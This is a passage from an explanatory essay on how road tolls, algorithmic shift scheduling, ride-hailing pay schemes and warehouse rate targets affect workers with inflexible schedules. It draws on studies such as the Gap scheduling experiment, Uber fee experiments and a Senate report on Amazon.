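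Janson and Levinson therefore also changed the pricing rule without telling drivers. Two of their three experiments gave noisy results. In the third, which lasted five weeks, the average toll was 39% higher than a year earlier and the express lane was 8% fuller. In the weeks just before, under the old rule, the lane had been 6% emptier than a year earlier. After adjusting for that 6% decline, they calculated an elasticity of 0.34.

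Their explanation is that drivers took a high toll as a sign of a jam ahead. A driver who thinks that a $2 toll will save two minutes and a $4 toll will save ten may prefer to pay $4. If drivers knew how much time they would save, a higher price would presumably deter them as usual. The number of carpools also held up better during the experiment than in the weeks before it, which fits this explanation because carpoolers could learn about traffic from the price without paying it.

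Even the third experiment doesn't settle the matter. Janson and Levinson expected the new rule to raise the average toll by about 15%, far less than the actual increase. Since the toll also rises when the lane fills up, some of the increase probably came from heavier use of the lane. The signal effect could have caused that heavier use, but so could an unusually busy month.

If the effect is real, the controller can make the problem worse. Suppose there are 25 vehicles per mile in the express lane, the toll is $2 and the algorithm adds 50 cents. With an elasticity of 0.34, the lane gains about two vehicles per mile. The Minneapolis rule would add another 50 cents for that increase, but a cap stops the loop here because the toll can't exceed $2.50 until there are 32 vehicles per mile. A system without such a cap could keep raising the toll until it was high enough to drive people away. Signs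 showing the travel time in both lanes would be a simpler solution, since drivers would no longer have to guess it from the price.

### Are inflexible drivers few enough to compensate?

One view of these results is that road charges hurt few people who have no choice, and that the revenue can easily compensate them. London's higher earners pay most of the charge, poorer drivers near Seattle benefit overall, and New York's toll helps far more drivers than it charges. In Bangalore, Kreindler found that low-wage commuters would gain more than high-wage ones from an equal rebate if preferences scale with wages, because low-wage commuters take shorter trips.

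But most of that evidence sorts people by income, and a low income isn't the same as a fixed schedule. Hall estimated that about half of travelers strictly prefer their current travel time. In Bangalore, peak commuters were worse off even after an equal rebate, and the Los Angeles results suggest that people pay mainly when they have a deadline. So inflexible drivers seem to bear much of the cost, even where the poor as a group don't.

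Either view could be right about New York. The city had expected to collect more than $550 million from the toll in 2025, according to the Trains.com article *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*. Suppose 10,000 low-paid shift workers have to drive into the zone 240 days a year. Refunding their tolls in full would cost $21.6 million, or about 4% of that revenue. Refunding 100,000 such workers would cost 39%. Cameras counted nearly 270,000 passenger cars entering the zone on an average weekday in the first two months, which is consistent with either number of workers.

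## What happens when software sets the shifts?

The designers of a road toll treat the cleaner's 7:00 start as fixed, but somebody at the hospital chose it. In many shops and restaurants, software now proposes who works when. It lets employers use just-in-time scheduling, which means assigning, changing or cancelling shifts at short notice to follow expected demand. This relies on workers coming in whenever the store is busy, much as a toll relies on people adjusting their trips when the price changes.

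### From a sales forecast to a roster

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, describes how large retailers build a schedule. The finance department looks up a store's sales or customer numbers for the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for trends and weather. A formula converts that forecast into hours of labor. The software fills the hours with full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to the times they have said they can work.

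Suppose a clothing store had 100 customers between 2:00 and 3:00 on a Saturday last year. Business is down 10%, so the software predicts 90. It schedules one worker for every 15 customers, which makes six people. If a forecast of rain lowers the estimate to 60, it schedules four.

To choose between rosters, the software uses a cost function, a formula that adds up what each roster would cost the store. A simple one counts wages plus the profit lost when there are too few staff. If cancelling a four-hour shift saves $60 in wages and loses $20 in profit, the store gains $40. The worker loses $60 in pay and may already have spent $40 on a babysitter. Together they are $20 worse off than if she had worked, less whatever the free afternoon is worth to her, but the formula doesn't count her gains or losses.

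The software often has no information about a worker's life outside the store except their availability, and it treats every available hour as equally easy to work. A parent may be free on Thursday evenings only when a grandmother can babysit. Someone else may be able to work until 10:00 but have no bus home after 9:00. Second jobs are also common, and Williams and colleagues found in a survey of Gap clothing stores that 49% of part-time workers had one.

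Managers know some of this and can change the roster. Many Gap managers did so because the software ignored workers' skills, and managers at another retailer edited 70% of the schedules. But they also had to stay within a weekly budget of hours. One Gap manager described emails to the whole district that highlighted in red the stores that went over their hours.

### Why people say they are free

Part-timers usually offer more hours than they get, so the software spreads a small number of hours across many people. Someone who lists 70 available hours a week can fill far more of the open shifts than someone who lists 25. If both want 20 hours, the second person is more likely to get fewer. A worker who notices this has a reason to list Sunday mornings as free and hope to find a babysitter if a shift comes up. When she can't find one, the system records that she was available and didn't show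 up.

The software stores only the availability people claim, so it is hard to know how many overstate it. But workers do face pressure to overstate it. Gap managers said they needed to hire people with more availability. Earlier research by Lambert, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that hourly retail workers can generally control when they don't work but often can't control when they do, so a worker who rules out Sunday won't necessarily get a shift on Tuesday instead.

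Many workers can't afford to lose a shift because they already have fewer hours than they want. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) estimated the gap from payroll records in Washington State. They ranked employers by where workers chose to move, then compared employers that paid similar wages but offered different hours. Actual hours differed from the best available hours by about 15% on average, and were usually too few. The average worker would need a 12% raise to be as well off as at an employer offering ideal hours. Workers at low-wage employers, and in retail, food and accommodation, were the most constrained.

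The method has to separate hours from other things that attract people to an employer, such as benefits and job security. The researchers adjusted for several of these, but a ranking based on job moves can't account for all of them. The finding still matters for estimates of labor supply elasticity. If a store raises pay and nobody works longer, a model could treat its staff as not wanting more work, when the store never offered them another hour.

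Some jobs require people to keep time free without a promise of pay. The Shift Project, a research group at Harvard and Berkeley, surveyed American service workers between 2023 and 2025. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports that 26% had worked an on-call shift in the past month. Employers had changed the timing of a shift for 63% and cancelled one for 15%, and 59% regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. The project recruits respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, so the percentages may not match the whole workforce exactly.

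### Scheduled hours and worked hours

Payroll records give a more detailed picture than surveys. In *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, Farkas (2025) studied nearly one million employees of small shops, cafés and restaurants that used Homebase, a scheduling and payroll platform, between 2016 and 2022. For each shift, the data contain the hours scheduled as of the day before and the hours worked.

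The data come from firms that use Homebase's scheduling software, but managers assign the shifts, so the data don't show that an algorithm made any particular change. The same gap could appear because a manager sent someone home, a worker fell ill or two colleagues swapped shifts.

The average gap between scheduled and worked hours was about 1.3 hours per working day, counting changes in both directions. Food and drink workers were scheduled for 25.5 hours a week but worked 23.1. The lowest-paid people tended to work less than planned, and the highest-paid tended to work more. Although people typically worked three or four days a week, most worked on about six different days of the week over a month, which makes it hard to book regular childcare or take a second job.

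Farkas also trained a machine learning model to predict a worker's scheduled hours for the next day from the previous two weeks of schedules, hours worked, pay and weather. Its typical error was 1.84 hours, more than a quarter of a working day. A worker trying to predict their own hours would probably do no better.

To test whether people have irregular hours because they like them, Farkas followed about 14,000 workers who moved between businesses on the platform. Those who left an unpredictable business for a predictable one soon had much steadier hours, and those who moved the other way had less steady ones. The employer affected how steady the hours were somewhat more than workers' own habits did.

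Weather affects how many customers come in, so it helps show where some of the changes come from. The gap between scheduled and worked hours was 10% to 15% larger on days below 30°F than on mild days. It was 4% to 5% larger with light rain and at least 10% larger with heavy rain. Some of the increase could come from workers who couldn't get to work. Farkas looked at the tenth of businesses with the steadiest weekly hours, where staff also face bad weather but managers seem to adjust less to demand. Bad weather widened the gap less at these businesses, which suggests that employers caused part of the increase elsewhere.

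### When the minimum wage rises

Farkas explains these changes with a model in which a firm plans a shift, then learns how busy the day is and adjusts the hours:

$$\text{change in hours} = \frac{p\,\varepsilon}{2(\gamma + pb)}$$

Here ε is how much more or less productive labor is than expected, p is the price of what the firm sells, b is how quickly extra hours become less useful, and γ is how much the worker dislikes a change. Suppose p and b are both 1, and ε is −4 on a slow day. If γ is zero, the firm cuts an eight-hour shift to six hours. If γ is 1, it cuts the shift only to seven.

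The firm takes γ into account because it has to pay enough to keep the worker. When a minimum wage forces it to pay more than that, it can change shifts more often without losing the worker. In the model, schedules therefore become less predictable after the minimum wage rises.

Farkas tested this in eight states that raised their minimum wage by more than $1. Average hourly pay rose by about 30 cents, with no significant fall in weekly hours. The gap between scheduled and worked hours widened by about 45 minutes a week, mostly because workers lost more of their planned time. The standard deviation of weekly hours roughly doubled, rising by nearly four hours. The daily gap grew by a further 8 to 17 minutes on days of extreme temperature. Schedules seemed to worsen more where unemployment was high and workers had fewer other options, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

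Two rough calculations estimate the cost of the added unpredictability. The first counts only last-minute changes, which grew in absolute terms by about 5 minutes a day, or 0.3 hours a week. Valuing an hour at between a third and three-quarters of the $9.87 average wage gives a cost of $1 to $2 a week, compared with a pay gain of about $10. The second applies the same hourly values to the four-hour increase in the standard deviation and gives a cost of $13 to $30, which is more than the pay gain.

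The lower figure is easier to defend. The higher one counts every extra hour of variation as an hour the worker can't use for anything else, but some workers will have found a use for the time or wanted the extra shift. Both figures include only the added cost after a minimum-wage rise, not the total cost of unpredictable schedules to workers.

### The Gap experiment

Retailers have long assumed that stable schedules would cost them money. In 2015, Gap agreed to test this in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen stores changed their scheduling, and nine served as a comparison. Gap had just told all its American stores to post schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the effect of further changes.

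Managers in the 19 stores tried to use standard start and end times and to give people the same shifts each week. They promised a core group at least 20 hours a week. Workers could swap shifts through an app, and 13 stores got extra staff when the researchers thought they were understaffed. To do this, managers often had to override the company's scheduling software, which made it hard even to copy a roster from one week to the next.

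Schedules improved modestly. Start or end times differed from the posted schedule in 41% of shifts under the new practices, compared with 46% without them. At best, the chance that a worker's scheduled shifts fell at the same time of day was 66% in the treated stores and 62% in the others.

The effect on the business was larger than one might expect from those changes. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) found that sales rose 3.3% and labor use fell 1.8%, so sales per hour of labor rose 5.1%. The earlier report by Williams and colleagues had put the sales increase at 7%. The 2022 figures compare stores by assigned group, whether or not their managers followed the plan. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports a gain of 16.4% from models that account for how fully stores adopted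 the changes. Because adoption was voluntary, that figure depends on stronger assumptions.

Part of the explanation is that people who worked regular shifts knew the stock and the weekly promotions. Managers said these workers also arrived on time more often because they could catch the same bus every day. Irregular start times were making people late, but the scheduling software had no information about buses.

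Workers' gains were less clear. Equitable Growth attributes the labor saving to better punctuality, not to cuts in scheduled hours. But Williams and colleagues found that workers were scheduled for about an hour less each week under the new practices, and about half the part-timers in both groups of stores wanted more hours. The core group's scheduled hours rose from 21 to 25 a week, but the group had only 77 people.

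The experiment has other limits. It covered a small number of stores at one clothing chain, and their managers had agreed to take part. Three of the 19 treated stores had helped develop the new practices and were not randomly assigned. Because the stores made all the changes together, the results don't show how much of the effect came from steadier shifts and how much from extra staff.

### Asking a server to stay late

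*Call to Duty* (Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of short notice, using data from 1.4 million transactions at 25 restaurants in an American chain. The restaurants posted shifts a week ahead. Managers sometimes added a shift later, usually with about two days' notice, and sometimes asked servers on the day itself to stay on after their shift.

The researchers compared the size of checks, adjusting for each server's usual sales, the size of the party, the time and how tired the server was likely to be. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in turn, so servers working late shouldn't have had stingier customers. Because managers might ask people to stay when business was unusually good, the researchers used another statistical method to correct for this.

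Checks were 4.4% smaller when a server had stayed late at the last minute. Customers' meals took as long as usual, but servers made less effort to suggest extra or more expensive items. When servers had about two days' notice of an added shift, checks were no smaller overall. One of the researchers argues in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws* that these shifts averaged six hours, compared with 2.5 hours for staying late, so the extra income may have made up for the inconvenience. Servers with strong sales records sold 4.3% more on the added shifts, while weaker sellers sold 1.9% less.

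The article suggests that lawmakers could therefore require a few days' notice instead of two weeks. That would protect sales, but sales are a poor measure of how much short notice hurts servers. A server who takes a Friday shift because rent is due may sell as much as usual after paying a babysitter double. The data also leave out servers who had to turn down the added shift.

### Why firms keep a practice that loses sales

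The restaurant study estimates that giving more notice could raise profit by up to 1%, a useful amount in an industry with margins of 3% to 5%. If firms are losing money by giving short notice, why do they still do it?

One reason is that they can see payroll much more easily than lost sales. Ten unneeded hours of staffing show up in that week's accounts, but a sale lost because nobody could find the right size does not. Gap did not track how long managers spent rewriting schedules either. One manager said steadier shifts had cut the job from three or four hours to an hour and a half.

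The forecast can also hide the loss. If poor staffing lowers sales this year, next year's forecast will be lower and will justify fewer hours, much as the airline's falling full-fare sales seemed to justify offering more cheap seats. Short hours can similarly reduce availability, because workers who get too few hours take second jobs and are then less able to fill a gap at the first one.

Head office may not hear about any of this. Williams and colleagues found that Gap's head office at first trusted the software over its managers and dismissed their complaints as "emotional scheduling." Yet much of the instability came from head office. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Managers also blamed late changes to promotions and deliveries, such as a shipment that was supposed to have 250 boxes but had 11. One store spent 70 hours preparing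 for an executive visit that never happened.

But some last-minute scheduling is probably profitable. A restaurant with an unexpected crowd may earn more by keeping a tired server on shift than by leaving tables unserved, and Kamalahmadi and colleagues recommend reducing the practice rather than abandoning it. The firm also doesn't pay for the babysitter a worker may need when a shift changes at the last minute.

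### Laws that charge employers for changes

Since 2015, nine American cities and counties and the state of Oregon have passed predictable-scheduling laws, also called fair workweek laws. Most require 14 days' notice of schedules and extra pay for later changes. Many also let workers refuse to open a store soon after closing it the night before. The extra pay puts the cost of late changes on employers, who can change the schedule, rather than on workers, who often can't.

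In Seattle, an employer who cancels a shift owes half the lost pay. For the four-hour shift in the earlier example, that is $30, so the store's gain from cancelling falls from $40 to $10. The store would still cancel, but the worker would lose less. The payment changes the store's decision only when cancelling would otherwise gain it less than $30.

Employers have argued that such rules would raise labor costs and force them to cut wages, benefits or hiring (Maurer, 2026, *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability*). The economist Aaron Yelowitz, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that few hospitality businesses can predict how many staff they will need. The Gap results show that much instability has other causes, but a clothing store's staffing needs may be easier to predict than a restaurant's.

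Schneider and Harknett review nine quantitative studies of the scheduling laws, including several studies they co-wrote. The largest surveyed 87,123 workers and compared five places that had passed laws with places that had not. The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, and the share with a changed shift time in the past month fell by 7 points. There was no significant change in cancellations, on-call shifts or usual weekly hours, and no sign that employers cut wages or benefits. Cancellations may have continued because the penalties were small or because employers ignored the law. In Seattle, almost half of covered workers still got less than two weeks' notice.

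More notice of shifts doesn't necessarily mean steadier hours. Kwon and Raman studied shift records from three retail chains in Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia and found that notice increased in all three cities, but the days and times people worked were as irregular as before. A parent might learn about a Sunday shift earlier and still have nobody to look after the children.

The main evidence against the laws is Yelowitz's finding, summarized in the University of Kentucky's *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full Time Work*, that they increased part-time work by about 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted more hours. But his survey data didn't identify exactly which workers the laws covered, and he had to assume that people worked in the city where they lived. Kwon and Raman's records, taken directly from employers, showed no change in total shifts or working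 time, although hiring fell 12% in Philadelphia. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) found no effect on employment in New York City's fast-food restaurants. A large loss of hours or jobs therefore looks unlikely, though weak compliance may have kept the effects small.

Some workers do seem to benefit beyond having more notice. After Seattle's law took effect, the share of workers reporting good sleep rose by 11 percentage points and the share reporting material hardship fell by 10. A small study of parents with young children in Emeryville, California, found that they worked fewer but longer days, with about the same total hours each week, and had less trouble sleeping.

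The effects were less even in Oregon. Gruber (2026), another study in the review, found no overall effect on jobs or hours in the affected industries, but in some estimates men gained work and women lost it. This may be because managers thought men would be easier to schedule under the new rules. If so, charging employers for late changes may have made them more eager to hire people who seemed always available. The laws also often exempt small businesses like those Farkas studied.

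## Do gig workers respond to pay the way platforms assume?

Ride-hailing drivers choose their own hours by turning an app on and off, so the platform can't order anyone to work on a wet Friday night and has to offer enough pay to make it worthwhile. With surge pay, it raises fares and drivers' earnings where requests outnumber nearby drivers. It can also offer a bonus for working certain hours or completing a set number of trips.

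How well these payments work depends on the elasticity of labor supply. Suppose drivers in a city normally work 1,000 hours in an evening at $20 an hour, and the platform raises pay by 10%. If the elasticity is 1.2, drivers work 120 more hours, and each extra hour costs the platform about $39. If it is 0.3, they work only 30 more hours, and each costs about $89, because most of the added money pays for hours they would have worked anyway. Even if no driver responds, a surge can shorten the wait for a car, but only by making some riders give up.

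### A week of higher pay

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how much drivers' hours respond to pay, because pay tends to be high when people least want to drive. Uber therefore let economists run experiments. In the fall of 2016, it offered randomly chosen drivers in Boston a week without its usual fee of 20% or 25%. For drivers who usually paid 25%, this raised earnings per fare by a third. In *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) estimated an elasticity of about 1.2, meaning that a 10% increase in pay led drivers to work about 12% more hours.

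Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018) report a similar experiment in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, run in Houston in spring 2017, when Lyft was not operating there. Women's elasticity was about 0.7 and men's about 0.3. Most of the response came from people who were already driving. A 10% higher offer made women only 1.2 percentage points more likely to drive at all that week, and men 0.4 points.

The Boston figure is probably higher in part because most drivers there could move hours from Lyft to Uber. Uber gains as much from an hour taken from Lyft as from a new one, but the switch doesn't put another car on the road. In *Outside Options and Labor Supply* (2026), Caldwell and Oehlsen find that access to one rival app nearly doubles drivers' response to a single platform's pay. Women were about twice as responsive as men to pay across the market, and at least as responsive to one company's pay.

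The difference matters for how much a platform can profitably pay. In the simple model that Caldwell and Oehlsen use, a company facing an elasticity of ε does best by paying

$$\text{wage} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times \text{value of an hour's work to the company}$$

At an elasticity of 0.47, the company would keep 68% of that value and drivers would get the rest. At an elasticity of 1, they would split it equally. The 2026 paper puts the company's share at 68% without a rival app and about 50% with one. By the same logic, a platform that tailored pay to each driver would offer the least to those who respond least to pay.

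### Constrained and responsive at once

The hospital cleaner who can't avoid a toll could be one of the more responsive drivers on a ride-hailing app. Suppose she looks after her son every evening except Tuesday and Thursday, when he is with his father and she drives for three hours. A 20% bonus on Thursday might keep her out for another hour, raising her weekly driving hours by 17%. The same bonus on Wednesday would not change her hours. Her estimated elasticity would be zero in a toll model and 0.8 in a pay model, and each estimate would be correct for the hours it covers.

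The Houston results fit this pattern. The response was largest among people who usually drove 5 to 15 hours a week and smallest among those who drove 25 to 40. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because one more hour is 10% of a ten-hour week but only 2.5% of a forty-hour week. People who already drive forty hours also have less time left to offer.

Women's larger response to pay doesn't seem to come only from driving less or having no other job. Among drivers who had recently worked more than 40 hours a week for Uber, women were still about twice as responsive as men. The experiment didn't measure childcare or other commitments, which may or may not explain the difference. But a system that used a weak response to pay to identify constrained people would miss anyone like the cleaner.

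A strong response to pay can also be a sign of need, as with the courier whose rent is due on Friday. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) cites bank-account data suggesting that people work more on gig platforms when their earnings elsewhere fall.

### The value of choosing one's hours

Chen, Chevalier and colleagues studied 197,517 Uber drivers in 20 American cities over eight months. They wanted to know each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would work for, in every hour of the week. A driver who works when the expected pay is $15 an hour but stays home when it is $25 must have had a higher reservation wage the second time.

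Suppose pay is $20 an hour. A mother would drive for $12 an hour from 6:00 to 8:00 p.m., but would want $30 an hour from 8:00 to 10:00 because of her child's bedtime. If she can choose her hours, she drives for the first two and earns $40, which is $16 more than the least she would have accepted. A fixed four-hour shift would pay $80, but she would need $84 to accept it, so she wouldn't work at all.

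By this method, drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from less flexible ones. If they had to work fixed hours at the same pay, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds. In practice, someone who drove in a given three-hour block one week had only a 47% chance of driving in it the next. Pay also tended to be highest when few people were driving, such as 2 a.m. on weekends, which suggests that many drivers couldn't or wouldn't work then.

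The strongest evidence that platforms accommodate people's constraints is that Uber drivers can choose when to work. A driver who can't work on Thursday evening can leave the app off without asking anyone's permission. She loses that evening's earnings but can work on Friday instead. A shop worker who blocks out Thursday evenings may get fewer shifts, and one whose child falls ill has to miss a shift or find cover.

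But the estimate covers only people who chose this kind of work and kept doing it for at least 16 of 36 weeks, so they probably value flexibility more than most workers. One of the researchers worked for Uber and another was a former employee who held stock options, although Uber had no right to dispute the findings.

The comparison also assumes that pay would stay the same under fixed schedules. Because anyone approved to drive can log in at any time, extra drivers can push down everyone's earnings. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues themselves say that letting people drive whenever they want leads to low and uncertain pay. A company that limited the number of drivers on each shift might pay more.

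The model also expresses every constraint as a price. A father who can't leave his child alone at 8:00 appears to have a very high reservation wage at that hour. This does little harm when the aim is to measure what he gains from being able to stay home, but a platform that used the same number to set bonuses could conclude that a large enough bonus would get him to work.

### Who needs flexibility and who supplies it

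*Suppliers and Demanders of Flexibility*, by Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, adds age, sex and neighborhood income to the same Uber data. Drivers supply flexibility by working when pay is high, such as late on Fridays or after a big sports event. They need flexibility if a fixed schedule would take away much of what they gain from driving.

Women needed more flexibility on average and older drivers less, although people within each group differed widely. Drivers from low-income neighborhoods were an important source of flexibility. They may have had fewer other commitments during the hours they drove or needed the extra money more, but the driving records don't show which.

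Women's stronger demand for flexible hours also appears outside driving. For *Gender Differences in Preferences for Flexible Work Hours* (2024), Fakir, Qian and Sunder posted 320 job advertisements on an online freelancing site. Jobs with flexible hours drew 24% more applications from women and 12% more from men.

*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* covers more than a million American Uber drivers and finds that women earn about 7% less per hour than men. Experience on the platform, where people drive and how fast they drive account for the whole gap. Preferences for particular hours don't contribute to it, although people who need to choose their hours may miss the best-paid ones.

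### A score that rewards the right schedule

A platform can let people choose their hours and still make some choices costly. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies a ride-hailing company with over 90% of the market in an Asian city of about 11 million people. The paper does not name the company or the currency. It uses records of every completed trip in December 2018, made by 40,104 drivers.

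The company gave drivers points for completed trips, with more points when it wanted more cars, mainly from 10:00 to 4:00 and after 7:00 in the evening. Each driver's score was the total over the previous 30 days. When a rider requested a car, the software looked for drivers within about three kilometers and gave priority to those with higher scores. The app showed drivers their score, how it compared with others in the city and how to earn more points.

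Chen, Luo and Yuan couldn't see the scores, so they divided drivers by schedule. They counted a driver as favored if he or she worked at least two hours in a row during the rewarded times on at least 8 of the month's 21 workdays. Favored drivers averaged 159 hours a month, while the others averaged 26. In the same hour of the same day, favored drivers earned 8.2% more. They received 7.1% more orders, spent 10.5% less time waiting and had slightly fewer riders cancel on them.

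The researchers looked for other explanations, such as favored drivers knowing better places to wait, rejecting bad trips or driving faster, but these didn't account for the gap. The label doesn't mean that favored drivers gave better service. By contrast, *More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025) describes a delivery platform that directs more orders to drivers who provide high-quality service, which a part-timer could at least hope to do.

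The cleaner with two free evenings would have little chance of a high score. Favored drivers completed about 301 trips a month and the others 46, so the favored drivers would have more than six times as many points even if every trip earned the same number of points. If she and a full-time driver were waiting on the same street, the next request would probably go to the full-time driver.

Hourly pay was more closely tied to when people worked than to how much they worked. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile in total monthly hours was associated with 0.9% higher hourly pay, compared with 6.4% for the same increase in the share of time spent at rewarded hours. A parent who could drive only from 7:00 to 9:00 in the morning would therefore be at a disadvantage even if they could drive every day.

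### Why the score saves the platform money

At some hours, more people want to drive at the going rate than the platform has trips for. The platform can give those trips to drivers who also work unpopular hours, which lets it offer less extra pay for the unpopular hours.

Average pay was about 50 an hour in the local currency. For one group of drivers, the estimated reservation wage (the lowest pay they would work for) was around 25 in the morning and 68 late at night. A driver in this group would need 18 more than average pay to work a late hour. Being given priority is worth about 3.8 an hour, so five other hours of priority would make up the difference.

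Chen, Luo and Yuan list Uber, Bolt, Didi, DoorDash and Deliveroo among other platforms that use similar rewards, giving some workers priority or paying bonuses for completing many trips. The economist Nick Buchholz points out in a 2024 discussion of *Driving the Drivers* that such rewards also make it costly to switch platforms. A driver three trips short of a bonus has a good reason to ignore a better offer from a rival, and one who has to stop for the school run may get no bonus for the trips already completed.

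### What would happen without the score

Chen, Luo and Yuan built a model of the city's riders and drivers and simulated sending each request to a random nearby driver. In the table, surplus means how much better off people are than they would be with their next best option.

| Change after abolishing the score | Fares held fixed | Platform resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | None | +7.79% |
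| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Riders' surplus | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Drivers' surplus | +0.14% | +0.49% |
| Total surplus | −7.16% | −0.64% |

With fares fixed, too few people drive at midday and in the late afternoon, so many riders can't get a car. Higher fares bring some drivers back and reduce requests. About 10% of drivers move from the favored schedule to a freer one, and they gain the most, 3.8%. Drivers who already had freer schedules gain 1%, and those who keep the favored schedule lose 0.2%.

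The case for keeping the score is therefore that it makes rides cheaper and easier to get and costs drivers little on average. The figures in the table imply that drivers hold about 41% of the total surplus. Abolishing the score would do more good than harm only if a dollar to a driver counted about four times as much as a dollar to a rider or the platform. In the earlier toll example, a weight of 1.07 on the fixed drivers was enough to cancel the gain.

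The model may overstate the losses from abolition because it fixes drivers' share of the fare at 79.1%, so the platform can pay more at unpopular hours only by charging riders more. A real company could use part of its commission instead. The assumed shape of demand makes riders' losses exactly equal to the platform's, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

Abolishing the score wouldn't help every disadvantaged driver either. People without local household registration, which affects access to schools and housing, made up 69% of favored drivers and 53% of the others. They tended to work long hours with or without the score, and some have few other ways to earn a living, so losing their priority would hurt them. The effect on women is unclear because more of them work short schedules, which the score penalizes, but those who work long ones would lose out.

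### Lyft's earnings guarantee

In February 2024, Lyft promised drivers in its larger markets at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If riders paid $1,000 after those fees and a driver had earned $640, Lyft would add $60. It also began showing drivers how it divided each fare. Other markets got both changes three months later.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) used the delay to compare drivers in Los Angeles with those in two neighboring markets, across about 47 million rides. Weekly hours on Lyft rose by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. The increase was 26% larger for full-time drivers than for part-time ones. It was also larger for drivers who had been getting a below-average share of fares and for those who seemed less tolerant of uncertainty.

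One explanation is that people who live on their driving income care about how predictable it is, while people driving for a little extra money can tolerate a bad week. A bonus that raises average pay but makes it more erratic could then lead drivers to work fewer hours than the platform expects. However, the guarantee removed only one kind of risk. A driver with few passengers still had a bad week, because the guaranteed 70% came to very little.

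The result also mixes several effects, because hourly earnings rose and drivers got more information at the same time as the guarantee. Early results suggest that people who also drove for other apps responded more, so some of the added hours probably shifted from Uber. In Houston, part-time drivers responded most to higher pay, but that raise lasted a week. A lasting change gives full-time drivers more reason to switch apps or rearrange their work.

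### Income targets and car payments

A driver who needs a certain amount of money might work less when pay rises. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, using data from a New York ride-hailing platform, including the offers people saw when they chose not to work. Higher hourly pay made people more likely to drive and led them to drive for longer. But the more they had already earned that day or week, the less likely they were to continue, as if they were working toward a target. They were more likely to continue if they had already worked for longer.

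In simulations, a platform that ignored these habits had 10% to 17% too few drivers. One that allowed for them when setting bonuses could get 22% more driving for the same money. Tiredness could explain part of the apparent targeting, since people who have earned a lot have often worked hard.

Car debt could give a driver a real income target. A driver who owes $300 a week on her car needs 15 hours to cover it at $20 an hour and 20 hours at $15. If her pay fell from $20 to $15 and she drove the extra five hours to meet the payment, the pay cut would look harmless in the platform's records. She could keep this up only while she could find the extra hours, and after that she might lose both the car and the job.

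There is little direct evidence on how often debt keeps people driving when they would rather stop. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues treat the choice of car as already made and include its costs in drivers' reservation wages. Caldwell and Oehlsen adjust for whether a driver leased a car through Uber's program, but their elasticities combine those drivers with everyone else. Neither approach shows whether debt has this effect.

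In a second stage of the Boston experiment, drivers could pay Uber a weekly sum, much like a taxi lease, in return for a lower fee or none. A $100 lease that removed a 25% fee would pay for itself once a driver's weekly fares passed $400. Angrist and colleagues found that many drivers who would have earned more with a lease turned it down. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) calculates from their results that those who declined and then drove gave up an expected $115 on average. Some may not have understood the offer, but refusing would also make sense for a parent who might have to stay home all week with a sick child and still owe the $100.

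## What happens when an algorithm sets the pace of work?

Software often decides how fast warehouse pickers and delivery riders should work. Unlike ride-hailing drivers, they can't turn the app off in the middle of a shift when they're tired. The software bases the pace on how fast people worked before. Its records contain scans, times and distances, but they don't show whether someone kept up by skipping a toilet break or running a red light.

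### From scans to warnings

Much of the public evidence on warehouse targets comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained some internal documents. The workers had come forward themselves, so their experiences may not be typical.

Every time a worker scans an item, the software records the time. It uses these records to calculate the worker's rate (items handled per hour) and "takt time" (average seconds between scans). It also counts idle time, when a worker is inactive without a reason the company accepts. Workers told the committee about targets of up to 450 items an hour for picking goods and 600 an hour on one packing machine, or one package every six seconds.

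Each week Amazon compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may get a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. In 2020 the system flagged people in that group only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that safeguard still applied. If it did, someone picking 160 items an hour against an expected rate of 300 would be safe from a warning, even among the slowest 5%.

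Amazon replied that its expectations are reasonable because they are based on what the team at each site is achieving, adjusted for factors such as the season. It said it asks only for what the vast majority of workers show can be done.

Idle time is harder to defend as a measure of effort. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift, including time spent in the toilet or waiting for a machine to work. That is about 2,490 scans in nine hours. If he was away for 20 minutes, he had to average 12.5 seconds for the rest of the shift.

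Another worker had 48 minutes of idle time and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager subtracted 14 minutes for walking there and back in a million-square-foot building, and gave a written warning for the other 34. The warning described that time as within the worker's control. This treated a gap in the scans as a choice, much as the toll model treated the cleaner's 7:00 trip as a preference.

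### When coping looks like capacity

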